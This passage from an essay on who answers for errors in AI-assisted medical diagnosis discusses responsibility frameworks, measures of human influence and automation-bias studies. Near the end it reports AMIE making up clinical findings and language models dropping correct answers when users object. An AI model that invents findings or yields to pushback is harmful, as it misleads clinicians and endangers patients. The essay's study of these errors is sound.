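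Before anyone uses the X-ray system, the hospital, its radiologists and the developer might sign a contract agreeing that if the system contributes to a missed cancer, the doctor will tell the patient what happened, the hospital will pay for the extra care, and the developer will investigate the image and report what it finds. The patient would get an explanation and paid care without having to prove that anyone did wrong.

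An agreement like this would give patients much of what they need, but it would not close the culpability gap. Volunteering to explain, apologise and pay does not make someone blameworthy, just as a bystander does not become guilty of a theft by offering to return the money.

Another weakness is that the arrangement is voluntary. The developer, which has the most information about the system and perhaps the most money, can refuse, while the doctor hardly can because the patient is sitting in front of her. A hospital could get round this by making the agreement a condition of purchase. *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, by Wiliński and Ranisch, proposes a "normatively grounded" version for healthcare. A good normative basis would help by explaining why a company ought to accept its share.

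The least convincing step in the argument is from accepting responsibility for using a system to being permitted to use it. Promising to apologise does not make it acceptable for a hospital to use a badly tested system. The hospital first needs evidence that the system is safe enough, and the promise then covers the harms that remain.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would rather design hospitals and software so that the gaps do not open. Their approach is meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018 from a theory of how people control their own actions. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, apply it to medicine. It has two conditions:

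- **Tracking:** the whole arrangement of people and technology responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, including their values and intentions.
- **Tracing:** at least one person in the arrangement understands what the system can really do and recognises her moral responsibility for its behaviour.

Having a human in the loop may satisfy neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition. If the man with the missed cancer had lost weight, tracking failed because the software could not take this into account and nothing prompted the doctor to ask about it. Tracing also failed if the managers assumed that the developer had tested the system on patients like theirs and the doctor assumed that the managers had checked.

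Pozzi and Santoni de Sio include patients among the people who should have some control. They discuss an AI system that helps clinicians manage pain, and argue that patients can suffer an epistemic injustice if the process gives too little weight to what they know. The patient is then wronged as a knower, and the process no longer tracks his reasons. This argument is persuasive for pain, where the patient's own account is usually the best evidence. It is less persuasive for a shadow on a scan, though the patient's history still matters when interpreting it.

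A hospital can check the two conditions before anyone is hurt, which is an advantage over arguing about blame afterwards. The conditions are less helpful when reasons conflict, because the tracking condition does not determine whose reasons should take priority. A radiologist may want fewer false alarms, a manager may want a shorter queue, and a patient may want the lowest possible chance of a missed cancer. An arrangement that satisfied both conditions would also still miss some cancers. Somebody would then be well placed to answer for the missed cancers, but we would still have to ask whether anyone was to blame.

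### Measuring the human share

If doctors meaningfully control a system, they should make some difference to what happens. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use information theory to measure how much. They define the human share of causal responsibility as:

share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's output. H(X) is the entropy of the decision, which is how uncertain we are about it before we know the output. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the output. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), although the paper misprints the second term as H(X). For a decision between two options, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is:

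H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose a system flags half of 1,000 X-rays as abnormal. If the doctor always agrees, we can predict her decision perfectly from the output, so H(X|Y) is 0 and so is her share. Now suppose she reverses 10% of the outputs at random. She still calls half the X-rays abnormal, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know the output, there is a 90% chance that she agrees with it, so H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits and her share is 0.47. If she ignored the system and tossed a coin, her share would be 1.

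A 10% rate of disagreement can produce different shares. If the system flagged only 50 of the 1,000 X-rays and she again reversed 10% of its outputs at random, her share would be 0.80. She would call 140 X-rays abnormal, including 95 that the system had cleared.

Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students, who played factory inspectors. Each student judged from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was defective, helped by a red or green signal from a classification system. Each student worked with a weaker and a stronger system. The experimenters controlled how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, and so how well the students could do alone. The predicted share in the table is calculated for a student who makes the best possible use of the system. The last column gives students' average rating, from 1 to 7, of how much they felt they had contributed.

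| Student's best accuracy alone | System's accuracy alone | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| About 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| About 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| About 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly close except when students with poor information had a good system. These students should have followed the system almost always, but they overrated their own ability, kept nearly half the influence, and distinguished good items from defective ones less well than the system did alone.

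Students judged their contributions quite accurately, but the questions behind the last column were about how much they had relied on the system, which is a little different from feeling responsible. Another question was whether a person with the system's help "remains responsible" for the classification. Students with poor information and a good system answered 4.3 on average, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescale the two sets of answers and find that they follow the same pattern. The raw scores still suggest that people may hold someone responsible for work she contributed little to, though the questions differ too much to be sure.

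In a second experiment, 30 students with poor information used two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart but had different thresholds. When the threshold suited the students' incentives, their predicted share was 12% and their measured share 43%. The other system was so cautious that it flagged 99.6% of defective items and 65% of good ones. The predicted share rose to 73% and the measured share to 85%, because a red signal now meant little and students had to judge for themselves. Whoever sets the threshold of a hospital triage system can therefore greatly change how much the doctor's judgement counts, even if her job description stays the same.

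### Influence and quality

Douer and Meyer's measure shows how much a person influences decisions, regardless of whether the influence is good. Suppose the system that flags half of the 1,000 X-rays is wrong about 100 of them, 50 that it flagged and 50 that it cleared. One doctor reverses exactly those 100 outputs and gets every case right. Another reverses 100 correct outputs, split the same way, and gets 200 cases wrong, but both doctors have a share of 0.47.

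The measure also treats agreement as dependence. Suppose half the patients in a clinic are sick, and a doctor and a system each correctly classify about 95% of the sick patients and 95% of the healthy ones. Their errors are unrelated, and the doctor never sees the system's output. Since both are usually right, they usually agree, and her share is only 0.45 although the system had no influence on her. Douer and Meyer describe the quantity as the person's unique contribution, meaning what she adds beyond the information in the machine's output. This is reasonable to measure, but it would understate how much a doctor has decided for herself when she writes down her own reading before seeing the system's output.

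Douer and Meyer say that the human share is particularly hard to determine when a person and a system work towards a result through something like a conversation. If a doctor tells a language model about the weight loss and then follows the model when it moves cancer to the top of its list, the formula assigns her no share of that decision, even though she supplied the crucial fact.

A share of zero does not excuse a doctor either. A doctor who accepts every output without looking at the film has no influence because she neglected her duty, but a colleague who examined every film carefully and found nothing to correct would have the same score. Douer and Meyer say that their measure is an average over many cases and does not assess responsibility for a single past event.

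### Adjusting blame for what people should have known

Assessing a single event means asking what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, do this with a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. They consider an AI system that decides alone when it is confident and passes the case to a doctor when it is not. The blame for introducing such a system depends on how much it increases errors:

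blame = max(0, P(error with the AI system) − P(error with doctors alone))

They reduce this amount if the system saves money or time. For a particular error, they ask whether the doctor would also have made it if she had decided alone, and assign responsibility as follows:

- If she would have been right, responsibility goes to the AI and to the people who designed the rule for passing on cases.
- If she would have been wrong and the AI passed her the case, responsibility goes to her.
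- If she would have been wrong and the AI decided without asking her, responsibility again goes to the AI and the designers.

In the last of these situations, asking the doctor would not have prevented the error. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designers responsible, because a system that meets proper standards should account for the possibility that human help might reduce the risk. Clifford's verdict on the shipowner likewise did not depend on the outcome.

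A test of the method used chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "normal", with a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. There were 158 errors. The "doctor" would have avoided 73 of them, and the AI had referred only 2 of the other 85 to the "doctor". The method therefore assigns 156 errors to the AI and its designers and 2 to the doctor, mostly because the AI was overconfident.

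These numbers illustrate the method but are little evidence of how real doctors behave. A neural network in the doctor's role cannot trust the AI too much or stop looking once it has seen "85% pneumonia", which is what went wrong in the X-ray story. The rules don't cover this either. Under them, an avoidable error is one that the AI failed to pass on, but a real doctor might get a case wrong because the AI's output misled her. Since software cannot take responsibility for a mistake, people have to take the share that the method assigns to the AI.

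Oddly, the method also holds the doctor responsible for errors that Qi and colleagues call "inevitable", meaning any error she would have made without the AI, whether because the case was beyond all doctors or because she was careless. Only the careless doctor should be blamed, since one who could not have done better fails the control condition. The method cannot distinguish the two because it compares the doctor's decision with the one she would have made alone, not with a competent colleague's.

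Still, this approach addresses a better question than the information-theoretic one because it takes into account what each party should have known. A doctor who always agrees with the system could be at fault even though her measured influence is zero. But the calculation does not determine what each party should have known. In the X-ray experiment, Qi and colleagues chose the rule that adjusts for what the AI should have known, and a similar rule for the doctor would have to specify what she must know about the system and which of its outputs she must check.

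## What must a clinician know and check, and are these duties new?

We need to settle what a doctor had to know before we can judge whether she should have known better. Babushkina and Votsis propose three duties, which follow from their argument that an AI output cannot support a diagnosis by itself. Each duty has a counterpart for the companies that develop and market the system.

| The clinician should | Developers and marketers should | In the X-ray case |
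|---|---|---|
| Understand how the system arrives at its output | Describe the process realistically and not exaggerate what the system can do | The doctor knows that the 85% comes from comparing the film with labelled images |
| Know the limits of the particular system | Supply a manual describing the model, its data set and the cases it does not suit | She knows whether the data set included scarred lungs |
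| Place the output among other evidence | Warn users that they need other evidence | She asks about weight loss and looks at last year's film |

The third duty probably protects patients most, and a doctor can fulfil it without knowing anything about neural networks. The first duty seems to require more technical knowledge than she needs. She could understand softmax and still miss a tumour because she never asked the patient about weight loss. Remembering that the system's output can only include diseases on its list would help her more.

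In her later paper, Babushkina adds a rule that clinicians who base a diagnosis mainly on an AI output must take "all precautions" against misunderstanding the system, misreading its output or relying on it too much. Nobody could follow this rule literally, because a doctor can always order another test. A workable rule would match the precautions to the possible harm. Babushkina also argues that a misdiagnosis is not an accident if the clinician ignored available knowledge that could have prevented it, though she concedes that such knowledge often reaches users in a poor form.

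### Turning duties into skills

Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Responsibility beyond design*, describe duties that a supervisor could observe. They start from entrustable professional activities, the tasks that a trainee doctor may do unsupervised once she has shown that she can do them. A list for radiologists has ten, such as interpreting examinations and obtaining consent, but none explicitly mentions technical competence. Sand and colleagues would add six skills:

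1. Telling the patient how uncertain the result is, and whether the accuracy figures come from experiments or from real clinics.
2. Judging whether an output is reasonable for the procedure.
3. Knowing what data the system uses and how good they are.
4. Watching for a decline in one's own skills, and practising to prevent it.
5. Remembering which task the system performs. One that detects prostate cancer usually misses other cancers, so a clear result does not mean a healthy patient.
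6. Monitoring the system over time, since a software update or a hacker could change its accuracy.

Some of these are harder than they look. For the first, Sand and colleagues mention sensitivity and specificity, but the patient wants to know how likely he is to have the disease, which also depends on the base rate. For the second, they give a deliberately exaggerated example, a system that suggests prostate cancer from a brain scan. Any doctor would catch that error, but the "85% pneumonia" in the X-ray story was wrong even though it was a reasonable result for a man with a cough and a fever.

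A doctor may also be unable to tell that her skills are declining. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, cite a study of endoscopists whose rate of detecting adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it regularly. Other changes over the same period could explain the fall, and a later trial found no such decline after researchers withdrew the AI. But no endoscopist could notice a difference of six percentage points on her own, so the hospital has to measure how well doctors perform without AI.

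### Systems that support reasoning

Another approach, proposed by Van Baalen, Boon and Verhoef in *How Artificial Intelligence can support the practice of doctors*, is to build clinical reasoning support systems instead of decision support systems. They describe diagnosis as building knowledge of one patient from tests, personal circumstances and discussions with colleagues. A machine can take over some of this work, but it has to fit into the doctor's reasoning so that she can take responsibility for the result.

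According to the paper behind their article, *From clinical decision support to clinical reasoning support systems*, this requires medical experts to help develop the system, which must use relevant, well-processed data and interact with the clinician. It must also show which factors led to its advice, so that she can judge whether they are medically plausible and apply to this patient. Such a system might mark the patch on the lung, note that a tumour can look similar and prompt the clinician to ask about weight loss, instead of displaying "85% pneumonia".

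As with post hoc explanations, the factors on the screen may not be the ones that produced the advice, but the doctor can still check them against the patient. The proposal to give statistics and pattern-finding to the machine, and interpretation and context to the clinician, is harder to defend now that conversational systems take histories and revise their hypotheses. It makes more sense to define the doctor's share of the work as what she must be able to vouch for, since we can no longer define it as whatever machines cannot do.

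### Patients as partners

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* proposes that patients help interpret the AI's output. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, it describes doctor and patient as "fellow workers". Patients would still contribute their preferences about treatment, as they do in ordinary shared decision-making, but they would also help to work out what is true.

The patient needs no medical training to ask why the shadow could not be something else, and to answer him the doctor has to find a reason other than the percentage. The paper cites research showing that people reason in a more balanced way when they know they must give reasons but don't know which kinds. Patients also have evidence of their own. Some systems predict whether a patient will misuse opioids, and a doctor who sees a high score may refuse painkillers to someone in real pain unless she treats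 his account as evidence.

The paper answers the objection that this burdens patients by distinguishing between being asked for reasons and being liable for the outcome. That distinction addresses blame but not the effort required of patients. A frightened or very ill patient may ask nothing, yet needs protection at least as much as a confident one. Sand and colleagues are similarly concerned that Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm's proposed right for patients to contest AI diagnoses would leave patients with most of the work of understanding the system. So the doctor should have her reasons ready even if the patient doesn't ask for them.

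### Which part of the conclusion was yours?

Hanhart and Zohar add to the earlier lists a duty to know which part of a diagnosis the clinician produced herself. They argue that a clinician who cannot say this cannot carry out the supervision that law and professional ethics expect of her. In an eye clinic, one system may outline the layers of the retina on a scan, another may grade the disease and a third may draft the notes. Hanhart and Zohar want trainees to be able to list these contributions and find the last point at which someone made an independent judgement.

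Whether a doctor reads the scan before seeing the system's output matters even when the two agree. If she read the scan first, agreement from a system with a good record is some evidence that she is right. If she saw the output first, the agreement may only mean that it influenced her. Hanhart and Zohar therefore recommend that trainees record their own reading before the output appears. They cite a randomised trial, using written cases and a language model, in which overall accuracy was much the same whether the participants' own judgement or the model's output came first. Recording a reading first may therefore take some extra time but lead to little loss of accuracy.

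Conversations with an AI make it harder to trace who contributed which idea, because questions, suggestions and revisions are mixed together. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who drafts an article with a language model and later struggles to defend its main argument, because the reasoning was never hers. A doctor could likewise struggle to defend a well-written assessment that she drafted with an AI for a patient's notes. She could avoid this by writing down her leading diagnosis, and what would change her mind, before she asks the AI her first question.

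How people use AI may also affect their skills. Kuhn and colleagues report an experiment in which 61% of the participants with AI access used it mainly to get solutions, and later did worse on their own than at the start. The 27% who used it for hints and clarification improved. The participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. The participants also were not doctors treating patients.

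### One consultation

Hanhart and Zohar give an example of what this would involve. A 58-year-old has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years, with no known damage to the retina. In primary care, the IDx-DR system examines a photograph of the retina and finds no sign of diabetic eye disease. US regulators authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to do this without a doctor's review. The photograph's quality is acceptable but near the lower limit of the range on which the system was validated. A trainee eye doctor must decide how much to rely on the result.

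The times in this table are illustrative guesses. Hanhart and Zohar say only that examining an unexplained output takes minutes.

| Check | Information needed | Who has it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient resemble the people in the trial? | Who took part | Developer | 30 seconds, with a one-page summary |
| Is the photograph good enough? | The photograph, and the system's accuracy on poor ones | Clinician has the first, developer perhaps the second | 30 seconds |
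| Does the result fit the other evidence? | Symptoms, blood sugar, earlier photographs | Clinician | 1 minute |
| What does the trainee see herself? | Skill in reading retinal photographs | Clinician | 2 minutes |
| What should the patient hear? | The chance of missed disease, and what the system does not look for | Developer and hospital | 90 seconds |
| Who contributed what? | A place to record it | Hospital | 30 seconds |

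These checks take six minutes per patient, or two hours for a clinic of 20. If the trainee made every check for the five patients at highest risk and spent one minute on each of the others, the total would fall to 45 minutes. Without the one-page summary, she might need half an hour to find and read the trial.

Some of the information is also hard to get. In the trial, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. With that accuracy, about 1.5% of patients with a negative result would have the disease if its prevalence in the clinic were 10%, and about 4.5% if it were 25%. The trainee cannot learn the clinic's prevalence from the trial, which deliberately recruited extra people with the disease. The trial's average results also don't show how well the system reads a photograph of borderline quality.

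Hanhart and Zohar say that a clinician cannot check an IDx-DR result against the patient's photograph. This is true of many family doctors, but the trainee in their own example can look for signs of disease in the photograph, even though she doesn't know why the system cleared the patient. A family doctor could make most of the other checks and refer the patient if something did not fit. But IDx-DR is meant to work without a specialist, so it would have little purpose if one had to read every photograph.

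No individual doctor can do the monitoring. Suppose the hospital's specialists re-read 200 photographs that the system had cleared, from a population in which 10% have the disease. If the system had not changed, they would expect to find about three missed cases, but they would find six or more about 9% of the time by chance. Detecting a real decline would take a larger sample, and probably records from several hospitals.

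### Old duties or new ones?

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) finds little difference between using AI and using other medical tools, such as drugs and devices, though doctors will need more education about AI. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) says the physician's ethical role does not change. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) lists skills such as recognising unusual cases, detecting implausible outputs and reporting incidents, and compares them with the competence needed to use ultrasound safely.

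Clinicians' duty to think for themselves about a patient is older than these AI systems. Van Baalen and Boon's 2015 paper, *An epistemological shift*, argued that doctors should keep their epistemological responsibility rather than hand part of it to strict clinical guidelines. Like an AI system, a guideline proposes a conclusion, and the doctor has to decide whether her patient is the kind it was written for.

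Some object that earlier instruments supplied evidence, whereas AI supplies the conclusion. That difference would explain why, as Sand and colleagues noticed, people often demand explanations of how AI produces its outputs, although the radiologists' list does not require radiologists to explain how an MRI scanner produces its images.

But earlier technologies also proposed conclusions. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates the first use of such systems to the 1980s. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity have long printed a suggested interpretation beside the trace. Sand and colleagues cite a 2003 study that examined computer support as a source of error in reading those traces.

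Hanhart and Zohar make a more careful case for novelty. They accept that doctors have always relied on colleagues whose reasoning they could not fully inspect, but see three differences between a colleague and an AI system:

- Nobody can question the system or hold it to account.
- Its errors affect whole groups of patients, in every hospital that uses it. A sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an external test.
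- Its credentials describe a population, while the doctor must decide about one person.

The system also produces an output for every patient, whether or not the doctor is in doubt. In these ways it differs from a colleague, but much less from a laboratory test. A doctor cannot question a blood test either, and its accuracy figures also come from a population. Pulse oximeters, which clip to a fingertip to measure oxygen, more often overestimate oxygen levels in patients with dark skin. Hanhart and Zohar base their argument on the combination of features, which makes it stronger than an argument from any one of them.

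The case for new duties is strongest with language models, which can produce a diagnosis, a justification for it and a write-up in the doctor's own style. The duties proposed in 2021 and 2022 also fit these models badly. A general model has no single task for the clinician to keep in mind, its developer cannot describe its training data as a set of labelled X-rays, and part of its input is the clinician's own wording. The duty that still applies best is to consider the output alongside other evidence. *Beyond Automation* (2026) states a similar test of whether a probability can reasonably count as knowledge for this decision about this patient.

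The duty is old, but much of what it requires is new. In Code's example, a driver in Britain has an ordinary duty to know the rules of the road, but to meet it she must learn something she never needed at home. Hanhart and Zohar's comparison with drugs suggests how much a doctor should learn about an AI system. A prescriber does not need to know how a chemist makes a drug, but she must know when to use it, when not to and what harm it can do. For a drug, she can look this up on the label.

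### When the clinician cannot comply

Many clinicians have no equivalent of the label. In interviews for *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026), most said they lacked the technical expertise or resources to assess a system independently, so they had to trust its developers or their institution's review boards. One wanted AI to go through phased trials, as drugs do.

Whether it is fair to hold a doctor to a duty she cannot fulfil depends on why she cannot. If she skipped the training her hospital offered, the duty still applies. Sand and colleagues say trainees without the six skills should not use these systems unsupervised. If nobody offered any training, whoever introduced the system bears much of the responsibility. Some AI experts interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* (2026) accepted that unclear training about a system's proper use may shift responsibility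 back to its developers.

Diligence cannot give a doctor figures that the developer has not released. *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* (2026) includes "excluding algorithmic bias" in the physician's duty to review AI content, and holds her primarily responsible for malpractice that results from neglecting this review. But bias against a group usually shows up only across many patients, so she could review every case conscientiously and never see it. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* warns against requiring a review that exceeds what physicians can do.

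A doctor who cannot find out how an AI system performs on scarred lungs still has a smaller duty to treat its output as unproven for a patient who has them, tell him so and rely on other tests. She can do this only if she is free to set the output aside.

Lack of time is the most common obstacle to these checks and the hardest to judge. If the hospital allows ten minutes for an appointment and the checks take six, the clinician has to leave something out. She can give the full checks to the patients who most need them, record only the checks she made, and tell her managers that the schedule is unworkable. If she does all this, the hospital is mostly responsible for the remaining failure because it set the schedule.

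Hanhart and Zohar put the first duty on the hospital's purchasing department, which should ask what a clinician could do if she doubted a particular result. The hospital must also give clinicians time to check results and opportunities to practise without AI, and it should decide which work to delegate. According to *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* (2026), medical departments have rarely set out this division of work systematically.

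This is a lot of work on top of the paperwork AI already requires. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) reports that the NHS has identified 29 compliance steps for introducing an AI system, 20 of them required by law. A hospital can spread the work over thousands of patients, whereas a doctor would have to do it in each appointment.

*Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (2026) proposes allocating accountability according to control and role. For health chatbots that patients consult themselves, it argues that clinicians should not answer for the internal failures of systems they did not develop, deploy, control or audit. The same principle applies to a hospital, because it can refuse to buy a system until the developer reports how it performs on patients like the hospital's own.

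## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice, and what reduces it?

Checking an AI output protects the patient only if the clinician can still disagree after seeing it. Researchers have run many experiments on how often wrong advice changes clinicians' conclusions, and a few on how to prevent this.

### Reasonable trust and over-reliance

Counting how often clinicians follow wrong advice is easier than judging how often they should have rejected it. In the earlier example, the system is right about 95% of cases and the doctor about 85%. If she can't tell which of them is right in a given case, she does best to follow the system every time. She would then make 50 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 150. All 50 would come from following wrong advice, but she would have relied on the system no more than its accuracy warranted. She would be over-relying on it if she ignored a good reason for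 doubt, such as the patient's weight loss.

The simplest way to measure automation bias is to count answers that match the wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of radiology residents, counted a response as biased if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. But some residents might have made the same mistake without the AI, so this method needs a comparison group that does not see the advice.

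Another method is to have clinicians judge each case alone before they see the AI's advice. If a clinician's first answer was correct and she changes it to match wrong advice, researchers call this an accepted negative consultation. Such a change is better evidence that the advice caused the error, although a clinician who was unsure of her first answer may have had good reason to change it. Both methods measure commission errors. To measure omission errors, researchers take cases where the system missed a disease and compare how often clinicians find it with and without the system.

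### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

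| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average got most of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong.

These figures are now a historical benchmark, and they do not show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI system. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so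 we don't know how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. Part of their trust was reasonable, since ten good suggestions in a row are some evidence that a system is reliable.

Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* than in mammography. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging arteries. When the AI wrongly flagged one, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, but among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. Still, the difference makes sense, because an expert can look at the flagged artery and see that it is normal, whereas checking a suggested BI-RADS category means grading the whole image again.

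Some of this bias may have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, believing it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### When the system misses a cancer

A system can also mislead by not flagging anything. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a commercial AI system and ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

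The readers' eyes settled slightly less often on images of these cancers with AI (0.44 fixations per second) than without it (0.47). That is a small change for such a large loss of accuracy, so perhaps the readers still saw many of the suspicious areas but dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

False alarms had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm study. When the AI flagged something in a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. Only two marked anything after the AI added three prompts with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. The low scores may have reassured readers.

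Taib and colleagues deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many cancers radiologists overlook in ordinary screening because of AI. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, is better evidence about the overall effect. Among almost 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. So a system may cause some omission errors and still help radiologists find more cancers overall.

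### Changing a correct judgement

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

The experts were more accurate overall with AI, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate and accepted inaccurate advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. These figures look much smaller than those from mammography because they count only correct answers that turned into errors, whereas Dratsch and colleagues counted all the errors radiologists made when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

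Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. More experienced experts, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI.

The experiment also measured how much the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final ones. A common measure in this field is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

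If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight she gave the advice is 10/20, or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own. They call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information one has already seen.

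However, giving equal weight to both estimates may be sensible. If they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, their average is usually better than either one, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats a weight of 0.5 as generally rational. The reversed judgements are therefore better evidence of a problem than the average influence is.

### Wrong advice from language models

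Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in Pakistan that *NEJM AI* published in 2026. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they chose. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

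According to the preprint, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Only three of the six recommendations contained errors, so a loss of 14 points across all six cases could mean a loss of about 28 points on those three. But both groups had AI advice, and some of the gap may exist because good advice helped the other group. The trial therefore does not show how much worse the misled physicians did than they would have done without AI.

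*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without AI suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the others, it ran in the background and the doctor couldn't see its suggestions. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations where they saw the suggestions and 62.3% where they didn't.

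When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. The 17-point difference suggests over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from a slight benefit to a large harm. One of the paper's listed affiliations is with the company that makes the assistant.

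The 38.8% is interesting because the assistant knew only what it heard in the conversation. If the doctor never asked about weight loss, the assistant didn't know about it either, and both could independently reach the same wrong diagnosis. The doctor may then take the agreement as confirmation, although both conclusions depend on the same incomplete history.

Cardiologists did better with advice from AMIE, the Google system that took patients' histories in the Boston study. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. Specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with AMIE and 24.3% of those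 made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

The cardiologists reported that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained a hallucination (an invented or unsupported statement) that was likely to be clinically significant. In one case, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that the imaging report did not mention. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists overseeing the system identify hallucinations "most often", but the researchers counted only those the cardiologists reported, so the total excludes any the cardiologists missed. The lower error rate is better evidence that oversight worked. The cardiologists could also check AMIE's statements against the original scans, which AMIE did not have.

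AMIE corrected its fabrications when the cardiologists questioned them. This is only partly reassuring, because Ping and colleagues found that language models also abandon correct answers when a user objects.

Clinicians may not notice when an AI has misled them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and it rose without justification in about a third of cases. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents kept their grade after seeing an AI output but became more or less confident in it. They mostly said their confidence changed because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When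 residents changed the grade, they gave that reason about as often as they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

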